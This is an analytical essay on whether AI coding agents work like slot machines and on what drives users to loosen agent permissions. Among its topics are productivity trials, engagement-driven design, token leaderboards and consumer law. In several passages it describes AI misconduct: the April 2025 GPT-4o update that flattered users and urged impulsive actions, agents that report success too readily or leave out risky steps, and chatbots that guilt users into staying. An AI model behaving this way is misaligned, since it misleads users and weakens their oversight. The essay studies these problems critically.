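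This makes it possible to calculate when to stop. If each prompt takes five minutes of the user's time and a success saves an hour, another prompt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 8.3%. With this mix of tasks, the chance after two failures is about 9.5%, which justifies a third prompt. After three failures it is about 6.3%, so the user is better off doing the work by hand. The early prompts are therefore unlike plays on a slot machine, where even the first play loses money on average, but someone who goes on to a tenth prompt behaves as the gambling comparison predicts.

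#### A 95% success rate

If an agent succeeds on 95% of prompts, a success takes 1.05 prompts on average, and five independent prompts would all fail about once in three million sets of five. Almost every prompt is rewarded, unlike spins on a slot machine. Dixon and colleagues' single-line game paid out on about 5% of spins, so even an agent that succeeds 40% of the time rewards use far more often. If unpredictable success is what keeps people prompting, that effect should weaken as agents improve.

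That might not happen if users keep moving to harder tasks, and there is some evidence that they do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* estimates that 35.4% of individual Codex users in December 2025 sent at least one prompt for work that would take an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026, the share was 70.2%. Part of this rise could come from people sending more prompts, which gives each of them more chances to send a hard one.

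Harder tasks also fail more often. In its January 2026 Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its models, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none, even the newest, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

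But users who move to harder tasks may still succeed more often. In its March Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and were also more likely to succeed. People who do badly may stop using the tool, so this doesn't prove that anyone improved. Still, the finding is the opposite of what we would expect if users kept raising the difficulty until success was a gamble again.

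The way requests change during a session also looks unlike gambling. In the Codex data, the first request was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Users seem to ask for most of the job at the start and then refine it, whereas a slot machine player repeats the same bet.

### Dark flow

Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity that matches a person's skill and gives clear feedback. Gambling researchers use "dark flow" for similar absorption in slot machines. Dixon and colleagues measured it by asking players how much they agreed with five statements, such as "I lost track of time". People with more severe gambling problems reported more dark flow, especially in a 20-line game. Dark flow in that game was also associated with symptoms of depression, which fits the idea that some people play to escape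 a low mood, a form of negative reinforcement.

Thomas argues that much AI-assisted programming produces dark flow. She points out that programmers may not learn for weeks whether the code is good, and that large amounts of new code can feel like progress in the meantime. It is also unclear how well the challenge matches the user's skill. She also argues that users overestimate their control, since they often choose between options the model has suggested.

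The argument about feedback is convincing for qualities such as how easy code will be to change, but weaker where good tests quickly show whether the program works. Users who see a failure straight away are in a similar position to the players who heard a negative sound after a disguised loss.

Skill matters more when using an agent than when playing a slot machine, where practice can't improve the odds. But an agent can hide differences in skill. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, novices who used agents submitted code as accurate as experts' code while understanding it less. A novice could reasonably take that accuracy as a sign of competence, which is close to the mismatch Thomas describes.

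Her point about control also has some merit. The essay on blog.dave.tf warns that unpredictable results encourage superstition. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time, a useless phrase added to a prompt will appear to work 40% of the time, and the user may keep adding it. But some odd habits do help. The same essay cites research showing that pasting a prompt in twice improves the output of some models. Unlike roulette players, agent users can test their methods and sometimes find that they work.

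Agents also deliver results more slowly than gambling machines. Rewards generally reinforce behavior more strongly when they come quickly, and White cites an experiment in which a one-second delay badly impaired rats' learning to press a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain. In Pisklak and colleagues' simulated slot machine, the result took 2.4 seconds. The median turn in Claude Code lasts 20 to 45 seconds, depending on the study, and some turns last most of an hour. People can keep a goal in mind for far longer than rats can, so a one-minute delay does not necessarily remove the reward's effect, but it gives them time to think about something else or stop.

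Users can shorten the wait between results by running several agents at once. Three agents that each take 45 minutes can produce a result every 15 minutes. White suggests that text and tool calls moving across the screen may also be rewarding before the result arrives.

Thomas relies mainly on Ronacher's account and a productivity trial, and neither measured absorption. Researchers could give agent users the five statements from Dixon and colleagues, but a programmer doing excellent work might agree with all of them. Absorption in slot machines is "dark" because the financial loss is known. Researchers studying agents would also have to check a month later whether the work had been worth doing.

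### METR's productivity trials

In early 2025, METR ran the trial that Thomas cites. It had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

The finding that developers lost time with AI tools while believing they had saved it shows that people can badly misjudge the tools' benefit. It is often taken as evidence that the tools resemble gambling, but it doesn't show that unpredictable rewards caused the misjudgment. Writing prompts may take less effort than writing code, and easier work can seem faster.

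The result also describes an earlier period. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The estimate for new participants was 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero effect.

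METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble reporting their time.

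Someone who expects a job to take ten times as long without AI has an ordinary reason to refuse to do it that way, though the refusal could look like withdrawal in an addict. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Self-reports have meanwhile become more enthusiastic. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suggests that people use AI for tasks that have become quick to do but matter less, which fits Ronacher's description of building tools that he hardly used. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two measures. METR could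 inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's newer pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of developers choosing their own tasks. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Although this compares two models rather than AI with no AI, it shows that results from early 2025 are a poor guide to the value of current agents. Users still overestimate their gains, but the claim that they typically lose time overall no longer has good support.

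### Evidence of compulsive use

First-person accounts are stronger evidence that some people have trouble stopping. Ronacher reports barely sleeping for two months. White describes coming to enjoy sending prompts more than finishing anything. LeadDev interviewed nearly a dozen developers, including a security architect who programs into the early morning and sometimes naps in his car at work. Another interviewee, Naz Avo, skipped sleep because he had not used up his daily limits.

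These accounts also suggest other motives. The architect said he was racing to build his ideas before somebody else did, and Avo was trying to get full value from something he had already paid for. A person could feel both pressures even if the agent succeeded every time. Avo later began closing his laptop at six every evening and reported that his work improved, so his case looks more like a bad habit than a loss of control.

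The newsletter essay mentioned earlier reports that a study of over 500 people found a 19.6% increase in code submitted outside working hours among developers who used AI tools. The essay does not name the study, so the figure still needs to be traced to its source. An agent can also submit code while its user is asleep, so the increase may not mean that developers worked longer hours.

Long hours of use are not enough for a diagnosis. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarize the usual criteria in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. Gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization recognizes, requires impaired control, giving gaming priority over other interests, and continuing despite harm, typically over 12 months. Another common list includes withdrawal, relapse, and needing more of the activity to get the same effect. Some of the developers' accounts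 describe conflict with sleep or work, but few contain enough detail to judge the other criteria.

Shen and colleagues studied 334 Reddit posts and comments about chatbots, not agents. They found reports of conflict and relapse. They also found three patterns of use, centred on role-play, companionship and the endless pursuit of information. Because they searched for people who discussed addiction, their results can't show how common it is. Researchers have developed several questionnaires for dependence on chatbots, but using one on programmers would need care, because someone whose job requires an agent may think about it all day without having a problem.

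Willingness to pay cannot replace such a questionnaire. The median participant in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but this might equally reflect dependence or how much easier the tools make work. METR considers the answers weak evidence, partly because a model estimated people's salaries and some people offered more than they earned.

There are good reasons to avoid the word "addiction" until better evidence exists. Critics cited by Shen and colleagues argue that even for chatbots, there is too little evidence of serious harm or impaired functioning. Self-diagnosis may also be unreliable. In a 2025 study of Instagram users by the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, far more people considered themselves addicted than reported symptoms that would put them at risk. Thinking of their use as an addiction also made people feel less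 in control of it. Developers who joke about being addicted to their agents may likewise be overestimating the problem, and the joke may make the habit harder to change.

A person can lose months of sleep without meeting a clinical definition of addiction. An employer who wants to know whether staff are in trouble can ask whether they have tried and failed to cut down on using agents, and whether they continue when the work no longer has any value.

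### What the schedules say about permissions

Schedule theory predicts fairly clearly that when success is unpredictable, users will prompt at a steady rate, persist through runs of failure, and carry on too long with tasks the agent can't do. Researchers could test these predictions in coded logs by comparing people who do similar work with agents that differ in reliability.

The theory explains much less about how users grant permissions. Clicking "approve" brings a predictable reward every time, because it removes the prompt at once and lets the work continue. A user who reads the prompt first gets the same reward ten seconds later. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, approving almost never causes visible harm. People can therefore learn through negative reinforcement to approve without reading.

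Turning on full auto-approve is different again, because a user may do it once and leave it on for months. Reinforcement schedules explain how often people repeat a response, so they are a poor guide to a one-time change of setting.

The eagerness for results that keeps users prompting an agent could still lead them to turn off its approval requests, since each request delays seeing whether the program works. But impatience doesn't depend on unpredictable success. A user who is sure the agent will succeed may find the interruption even more pointless.

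Unpredictable results might make people more careful. A user who sees 60% of requests fail gets far more reminders that the agent makes mistakes than one who sees 5% fail. As agents improve, they should become less like slot machines, but their users should also have more reason, good or bad, to stop reading permission prompts.

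## Inspecting the product's design and incentives

Engagement optimization requires the maker to have chosen something because it raises use. A slot machine pays out unpredictably by design, but a coding agent may succeed unpredictably simply because the technology is imperfect, and its maker would probably earn more by making it reliable. Other features raise use as a side effect. For example, a message that a long job has finished saves the user from watching the screen, but it also brings the user back.

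An agent may end every reply by offering to do something more because users asked for such offers, because the model learned to in training, or because the company found in a test that people stayed longer. Users can't tell these cases apart by looking at the product, so the evidence has to come from how the company made its decision.

### Evidence of engagement optimization

Software companies often use A/B tests to decide on changes, giving a random sample of users the new version and comparing them with users of the old one. The test records show which metrics the company looked at, and its launch criteria show which results were enough to release a change. Staff can describe what happened when someone's judgment conflicted with the metrics.

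Launch decisions are especially informative when measures of engagement and quality disagree. Suppose a new version of a coding agent raises sessions per user by 8%, but the share of the code it writes that survives for a month falls from 70% to 65%. If the company knew both figures and launched the version because of the increase in sessions, that would be strong evidence that it was optimizing for engagement. If both figures had risen, the launch would be little evidence of this, because people also return more often to a product that works better.

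A designer's sincere denial does not settle whether a product was built for engagement, because a product can come to draw people back without anyone intending it. Suppose a team makes 20 small changes for unrelated reasons, and ten happen to raise return visits by 1% each while the other ten lower them by 1% each. If the company launches only the ten that raise return visits, visits rise by about 10% in total, although no one designed any of the changes to bring people back.

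*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI used data on return visits to investigate users' complaints in autumn 2025 that Codex was getting worse. The team trained models to predict hourly user retention from inputs that included the software version, the time of day and the hardware that handled each request. Separate tests had found that some older hardware performed slightly worse. The retention analysis gave that finding some support, and the team removed the hardware.

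OpenAI measures return visits to its agent in fine detail, but in this case it used the data to find a fault. The team also advised users to keep conversations short and added a warning to that effect. This suggests that OpenAI isn't trying to make sessions as long as possible, though it may still want them to be frequent.

Staff testimony can be just as ambiguous. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes research by OpenAI and MIT that included a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm. The company may have been protecting its usage figures, but three employees said that some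 colleagues had thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, which could also explain the delay.

### Fogg's and Eyal's models

Two well-known models of persuasive design help identify features that could increase use. In 2009, the behaviour scientist BJ Fogg proposed that people do something when they are motivated enough, find it easy enough, and meet a trigger at the same moment. The easier the action is, the less motivation they need. A programmer meets all three conditions when they want a bug fixed, can request the fix in one sentence, and have just received an error message.

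Nir Eyal's 2014 book *Hooked* describes a cycle of trigger, action, variable reward and investment. The trigger may be a notification at first and later a feeling, such as being stuck. With an agent, the action is typing a request, and the reward is a result that may or may not work. The investment is anything the user adds that makes the next round easier or more valuable, such as a file of instructions, a connected email account or an allow rule.

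| Feature | How it could raise use | An ordinary reason for it | Possible effect on delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification that a job is done | It is a trigger to return | The user needn't watch the screen | The user can leave the agent unattended |
| Suggested next step | It is a trigger, and accepting takes one keystroke | It saves typing | The agent has more say in what gets done |
| Streak or ranking | It adds motivation, and stopping means losing the streak | Some people like to see their own statistics | It rewards volume and not checking |
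| Usage-limit reset | It is a trigger at a known time, and unused allowance feels wasted | Limits control the maker's costs | The user may start jobs just to use up the allowance |
| "Don't ask again" button | It makes continuing easier, and the rule is an investment | It ends pointless interruptions | It hands over permission directly |

All of these features exist in some form in current agents. For instance, in December 2025 Anthropic added a statistics command to Claude Code that displays a usage streak. A limit reset can affect users even if its purpose is to control costs, as it did the developer who skipped sleep because he had not used up his daily limits.

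The "don't ask again" button matters most for the charge of over-delegation. In Fogg's terms, it appears when motivation is high, because the user wants the interruption to end, and it takes only one click. Withdrawing the permission later is harder, because nothing reminds the user that the rule exists and they have to find it in the settings.

Someone inspecting a product can check how much a permission button covers, how long the permission lasts and how many steps it takes to undo it. It also matters whether a maker that tested several versions compared the damage that followed or only the number of interruptions.

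Neither model shows why a feature exists. A seat belt chime is also a trigger, and sharpening a chisel is an investment that makes the next job easier. Almost any useful product fits parts of both models, so a good fit is only a reason to ask for the test records.

Published studies of manipulation by AI assistants mostly examine what chatbots say. *DarkBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kran and colleagues, tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to bring out manipulative behaviour and found it in about 48% of cases on average. But its user retention category mainly covered attempts to present the model as a friend, which is a minor issue for a tool that edits files.

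Another 2025 study, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Several often tried to make the user feel guilty, acted needy or hinted at something the user would miss, and in experiments such replies kept people talking longer. One wellness app used none of these tactics, so the technology does not make them unavoidable. The study observed the apps' behaviour and its effect, but not the decisions that produced it. Researchers could test agents in a similar way by telling them that the work is finished and recording how often they propose more.

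### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of user feedback pushing a model toward harmful behavior. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or good judgment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

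The sycophancy came partly from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

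The update then passed most of its checks. Results on OpenAI's standard test questions generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. The company's A/B tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Employees later told The New York Times that users with the new version were also more likely to come back each day.

Some of the expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch checks did not test for. OpenAI launched the model because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

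OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first statement, which a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer account, it promised to do the following:

- treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good
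- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process
- give more weight to testers who use the model interactively
- let some volunteers try certain updates before release
- announce even subtle changes and their known limitations.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI selected a model's behaviour by how much users approved of it. The evidence that it selected for how much people used the model is a little weaker. Usage patterns were among the metrics, and return visits reportedly rose, but OpenAI attributes the launch to signs that users liked the model and doesn't say how much weight it gave return visits. Its account doesn't suggest that anyone wanted a sycophantic model, and as with the 20 small changes, the launch rule could produce one without anyone intending it.

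The case concerned a chatbot, and some parts of it apply to agents better than others. Flattery is less likely to satisfy a user who can see that the agent's program fails its tests. But an agent can also please its user by reporting success too readily, leaving out an awkward detail or going along with a risky instruction. A sycophantic agent asked to "clean up old branches" would be less likely to ask whether the user meant the ones on the shared server.

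A reward meant for chat can change how an agent behaves. codepipelines' *OpenAI Tracks Down GPT-5.5 Goblins* (2026) summarizes how OpenAI traced its model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which was especially noticeable in Codex. The company had accidentally over-rewarded creature metaphors while training a "Nerdy" personality. That habit was harmless, but a tendency to reassure people could spread the same way and would be harder to notice.

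### How agent makers earn money

In a policy brief on EU consumer law, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from engagement-driven business models. The argument is strongest for services that sell advertising, since every extra minute of use brings in money. For agents, the incentive depends on how the customer pays.

Some customers pay by the token, a piece of text about four characters long. Suppose a maker charges $5 per million tokens and spends $2 of that on computing. If an agent finishes a task in two million tokens, the maker earns $6. If the agent repeats work needlessly and uses six million, the maker earns $18 for the same result. This extends Braithwaite's point about charging by the prompt to long runs. Pausing the agent to wait for permission also delays the maker's income.

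Other customers pay a flat subscription. At the same computing cost of $2 per million tokens, a subscriber who pays $100 a month and uses 20 million tokens leaves the maker $60. One who uses 100 million costs $200 to serve, so the maker loses $100. The maker would prefer this subscriber to use the agent less but keep paying. In spring 2026, Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that GitHub Copilot and Anthropic were starting to limit less profitable individual users in order to serve businesses, but OpenAI was not.

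A company that charges a flat price still has some motives to increase use. A user who runs into the limit may buy a larger plan, and one with an established habit is less likely to cancel. A new company may also accept losses on heavy users in order to grow. But the company has much less incentive to waste tokens than it would if it charged by the token.

Extra token revenue also doesn't explain one important change in permissions well. Anthropic made automated review the default first on individual and team plans, where customers generally pay a flat fee up to a limit. Revenue from tokens would be a more convincing motive if the change had started with customers who pay for every token. Anthropic could still have hoped to attract or keep subscribers, but only its own records would show whether that was a motive.

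Customers who notice waste limit how much a maker can gain from it. Uber says it used up its 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Such a company has good reason to look for a cheaper agent, but it can only detect padding if it knows roughly what a task should cost. It could find out, for example, by giving two agents the same work.

### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

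Some of the heaviest use in 2026 came from pressure at work. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which used data from more than 85,000 colleagues and displayed the top 250 token users with titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at Claude Opus 4.6's list price. Some employees kept agents running for hours to raise their totals.

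The ranking was unofficial, but Meta had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. Engineers there told Gergely that the people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and that some outages seemed to come from careless AI-generated code. A software engineer at Microsoft, which had a similar dashboard, reported using the agent even for work that would be much faster by hand, for fear of seeming to use too little AI. At Salesforce, a tracking tool showed a minimum expected spend.

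Amazon employees reportedly set agents to unnecessary tasks to climb the company's leaderboard, KiroRank, named after its coding tool, Kiro. Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several thought managers were watching anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained of too little AI use. Amazon reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

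Both leaderboards soon disappeared. Meta's went down two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said the employee had decided to take it down. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We may be flying blind’* that Amazon shut KiroRank down on May 29. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly told employees, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon's replacement metric measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

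Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said of an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens, "Keep doing it. No limit." He later wrote that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind", according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. By September, Meta had reportedly removed token counts and AI use from its performance criteria, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*. It was also encouraging employees to try its own agent, Hatch, which reportedly uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding tools.

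A ranking can make people use an agent they don't enjoy. At these companies, it is a simpler explanation for a steep rise in logged use than the product's rewards. The pressure could also affect delegation, because someone who runs an agent only for the token count has little reason to read what it does. However, none of these reports gives figures on permission settings.

The employer is sometimes also the product's maker, as Amazon is with Kiro, and both Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in AI. One engineer at Meta suspected that the company wanted the leaderboard to generate training data for its next coding model. That is speculation, but it is a reason to ask who set a usage target and what they stood to gain from it.

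### Training on users' approvals

Even if nobody tries to increase use, training could favour agents that are easy to approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a possible feedback loop. Approval fatigue leads users to accept plans that merely sound good. The company treats each approval as a sign of success and trains the agent on it. The agent then produces more of what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans, which makes careful review even harder.

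Suppose alert users approve 90% of detailed plans and tired users approve 80%, because some tired users ask for a shorter version. Suppose also that alert users approve 60% of plans that are easy to skim but don't mention a risky step, and tired users approve 98%. If everyone is alert, training on approvals favours the detailed plans. Once more than about 63% of users are tired, users approve the skimmable plans more often, so training favours those, even if no one at the company wants careless users.

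Mitchell and colleagues argue that the loop is "potential", but they did not test this by training an agent or measuring whether its plans changed. Their evidence supports separate steps of the loop. Companies commonly train models on human feedback and often evaluate deployed agents by signals such as task completion and user disapproval. In studies the paper cites, people preferred and trusted sycophantic models, and gave favourable ratings to conversations with Claude in which their beliefs or actions became less aligned with reality. Most of this research concerns chatbots. The April 2025 update is a real case in which training on approval helped make a model worse.

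The least certain step is whether companies train agents on users' clicks in permission prompts. Mitchell and colleagues describe only what would follow if companies treated these approvals as success. Users accept nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, so the clicks would contain little information about quality. Responses to plans are a more likely training signal because users reject plans far more often, and a training process could learn a lot from comparing accepted and rejected plans. Coding agents can also learn from test results, which don't depend on how tired the user is but don't show whether a plan mentioned its risks.

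Researchers could settle much of this by training one copy of an agent on users' approvals and another on the judgments of rested experts, putting the same known errors in both agents' plans, and counting how many a new group of users catches in each set. In the meantime, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. They also want companies to check users' approvals against independent measures of how well people review before training on those approvals.

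### Laws on manipulative and addictive design

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Online platforms are services that store users' content and distribute it to the public, so the rule does not cover an email agent or a coding agent that works on private files. It could apply to a public marketplace where people share agents, but only to the marketplace's interface, not to the agents' permission prompts.

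The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would go further. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to materially distort their economic behaviour. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine traders up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

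The proposal also deals with addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the proposal and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use that term in their operative provisions. The Commission wants users to be able to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that EU consumer law protects. A regulator could therefore object to a design that keeps people using a service even if they buy nothing more.

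Critics disagree about whether "addictive" is a workable legal test. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that the proposal defines addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use, which might also describe reading a good book, and says there is no clinical evidence that such features cause addiction. But consumer law can address wasted time or money without a medical diagnosis. The Commission's estimate that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year includes the value of lost time. "Excessive" use is particularly hard to judge for agents, since long hours of use may be part of someone's job.

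Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) says in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf, while Sibony and colleagues leave open how well it would protect consumers in that area. Article 10 would probably cover a shopping agent that pressures a consumer into raising its spending limit. But the proposal concerns sales to consumers, so it would generally not protect a programmer who uses a coding agent at work. It is also unclear whether a "don't ask again" button that is merely convenient and badly explained would count as manipulation.

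California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. One of its rules requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so it doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent. It could cover a general assistant that offers companionship as well as carrying out tasks.

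An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, or from encouraging more use. Legislators removed this clause before passing the bill. Its wording closely matches the psychological definition of variable schedules. If a law applied it to coding agents, it could cover any agent that sometimes fails, because users of such an agent also succeed after an inconsistent number of prompts. A rule against engagement optimization would have to depend on why the maker launched a feature, so regulators would need access to test results and launch decisions to enforce it.

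## Separating reward from the other causes

A company's motives explain its own choices but not why users loosen permissions. Most of the users' reasons have nothing to do with gambling. A user's settings aren't enough to identify the reason, because someone tired of prompts and someone hooked on results may both end up on full auto-approve.

### Five explanations for looser permissions

A programmer might turn on full auto-approve in her third month with an agent because she has seen it carry out thousands of actions on the same kind of work and correctly concluded that it rarely does harm there. The explanation would then be justified trust. Or she might be tired of permission prompts, in which case the explanation would be relief, a form of negative reinforcement, because changing one setting ends the annoyance.

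A third explanation, intermittent reward, comes from the gambling charge. The agent's erratic successes may have kept her prompting and made her impatient with anything that delays the next result, including a request for permission. Fourth, pressure from a deadline or a manager who counts output could lead her to make the same change even if she trusted the agent no more than before and didn't enjoy using it.

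The fifth explanation is that average permissions can rise without any user changing their mind. If a maker loosens the default, people who never open the settings menu get looser permissions. The average can also rise because cautious users give up the product while the others stay.

Only justified trust guarantees that the looser setting is warranted. If the user loosened it for another reason, it may still be warranted by luck. For example, someone who turns off prompts about harmless edits purely out of irritation ends up with the setting they would have chosen after careful calculation. The causes can also combine, since a deadline makes every prompt more annoying.

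The explanations do make different predictions, which researchers can check in logs and experiments.

| Explanation | When permissions loosen | Effect of fewer prompts | After a failure | Careful and careless users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Gradually, as a good record builds up, and faster after a real improvement in the agent | Little change | The user tightens permissions for that kind of work | Careful users loosen them mainly for low-stakes work |
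| Relief from prompts | After many prompts, often in the middle of a session | Much less loosening | Little change, or a brief tightening | Careful users may loosen sooner, because reading takes them longer |
| Intermittent reward | During a run of mixed results | Some loosening continues, because the next result is still attractive | The user tries again and leaves permissions loose | People who find it hardest to stop loosen most |
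| Pressure of work | When a deadline or target arrives | Less loosening, if prompts were slowing the work | Permissions stay loose until the pressure ends | Whole teams loosen together |
| Defaults and who stays | At sign-up, or on the date of a product change | Individual settings stay the same | Cautious users leave, so the average rises | They differ from the first day and stay different |

Under the relief explanation, careful users have more to gain from switching the prompts off because they spend more time on them. Someone who gets 100 prompts a day and reads each for ten seconds spends almost 17 minutes on them, while someone who clicks at once spends less than two. A user who has been diligent in the past may therefore still switch the prompts off.

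An agent can fail by producing something useless, such as a program that doesn't work, or by doing damage, such as deleting the wrong file. If the gambling comparison holds, useless results should keep the user trying. Justified trust should depend mainly on damage, because a useless result is weak evidence about how often the agent does damage. A study that counts both as "failure" could easily confuse the effect of gambling-like rewards with justified trust.

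### Watching automation that sometimes fails

Psychologists studied how people supervise machines that mostly work long before coding agents existed. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) compared automation of constant and varying reliability in two experiments with 40 people in total. Researchers in this field use "complacency" to mean failing to keep watch because one assumes, without good reason, that all is well.

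Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the procedure in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. They had 24 adults do three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation: keep a target centred with a joystick, move fuel between tanks, and supervise software that monitored four meters for faults. The software corrected the faults it detected, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. Sixteen faults occurred at unpredictable moments in every ten-minute block.

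In the constant condition, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every block for half the participants and nine (56.25%) for the other half. In the varying condition, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants in both conditions therefore had an average of 45 missed faults to catch over the first ten blocks. For the last two blocks, the researchers switched the software off without warning to imitate a complete breakdown.

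After the fourth block, people in the varying condition caught more than 80% of the faults the software missed. People in the constant condition continued to catch few of them. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later block. When the software stopped working, people in the constant condition improved, but they still did not do as well as those in the varying condition.

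When the software's reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference to how well people monitored it. People whose software missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose software missed two. Changes in reliability did keep people alert.

People in the varying condition missed far fewer faults than the others. This counts against a simple gambling account, in which erratic performance draws people in and makes them less careful. For agents, the result suggests that users may be most likely to be inattentive with a product that performs steadily and fails occasionally.

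The experiment is a less direct test of the slot machine comparison than it appears, though. Missed faults came at unpredictable moments in both conditions, which differed only in whether the average rate changed from one ten-minute period to the next. A slot machine's odds are the same on every play, so in this respect the constant condition was closer to gambling. The experiment shows that people watch more closely when a machine's reliability keeps changing, but not how they respond to unpredictable results at a steady success rate, which is the usual point of the comparison.

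Participants also had no permissions to grant and gained nothing when the software worked. Someone who can't stop prompting an agent might still watch it closely, so researchers need to measure compulsive prompting and loss of vigilance separately.

Having other tasks also affected how well people detected failures. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the meters to supervise, the participants detected failures very well under both conditions. An agent user who answers email while the agent works is in the riskier position of dividing their attention, whatever the agent's pattern of success.

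Researchers also disagree about whether "complacency" is the right word for missing automation failures. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated how often a person in a multi-task simulation should check each task, given the cost of checking, and found that the best pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention less efficiently, but they improved over time. They argue that this improvement does not fit complacency. If they are right, a user may miss a failure because of poorly divided attention rather than misplaced trust, so we can't infer the user's attitude from the detection rate alone.

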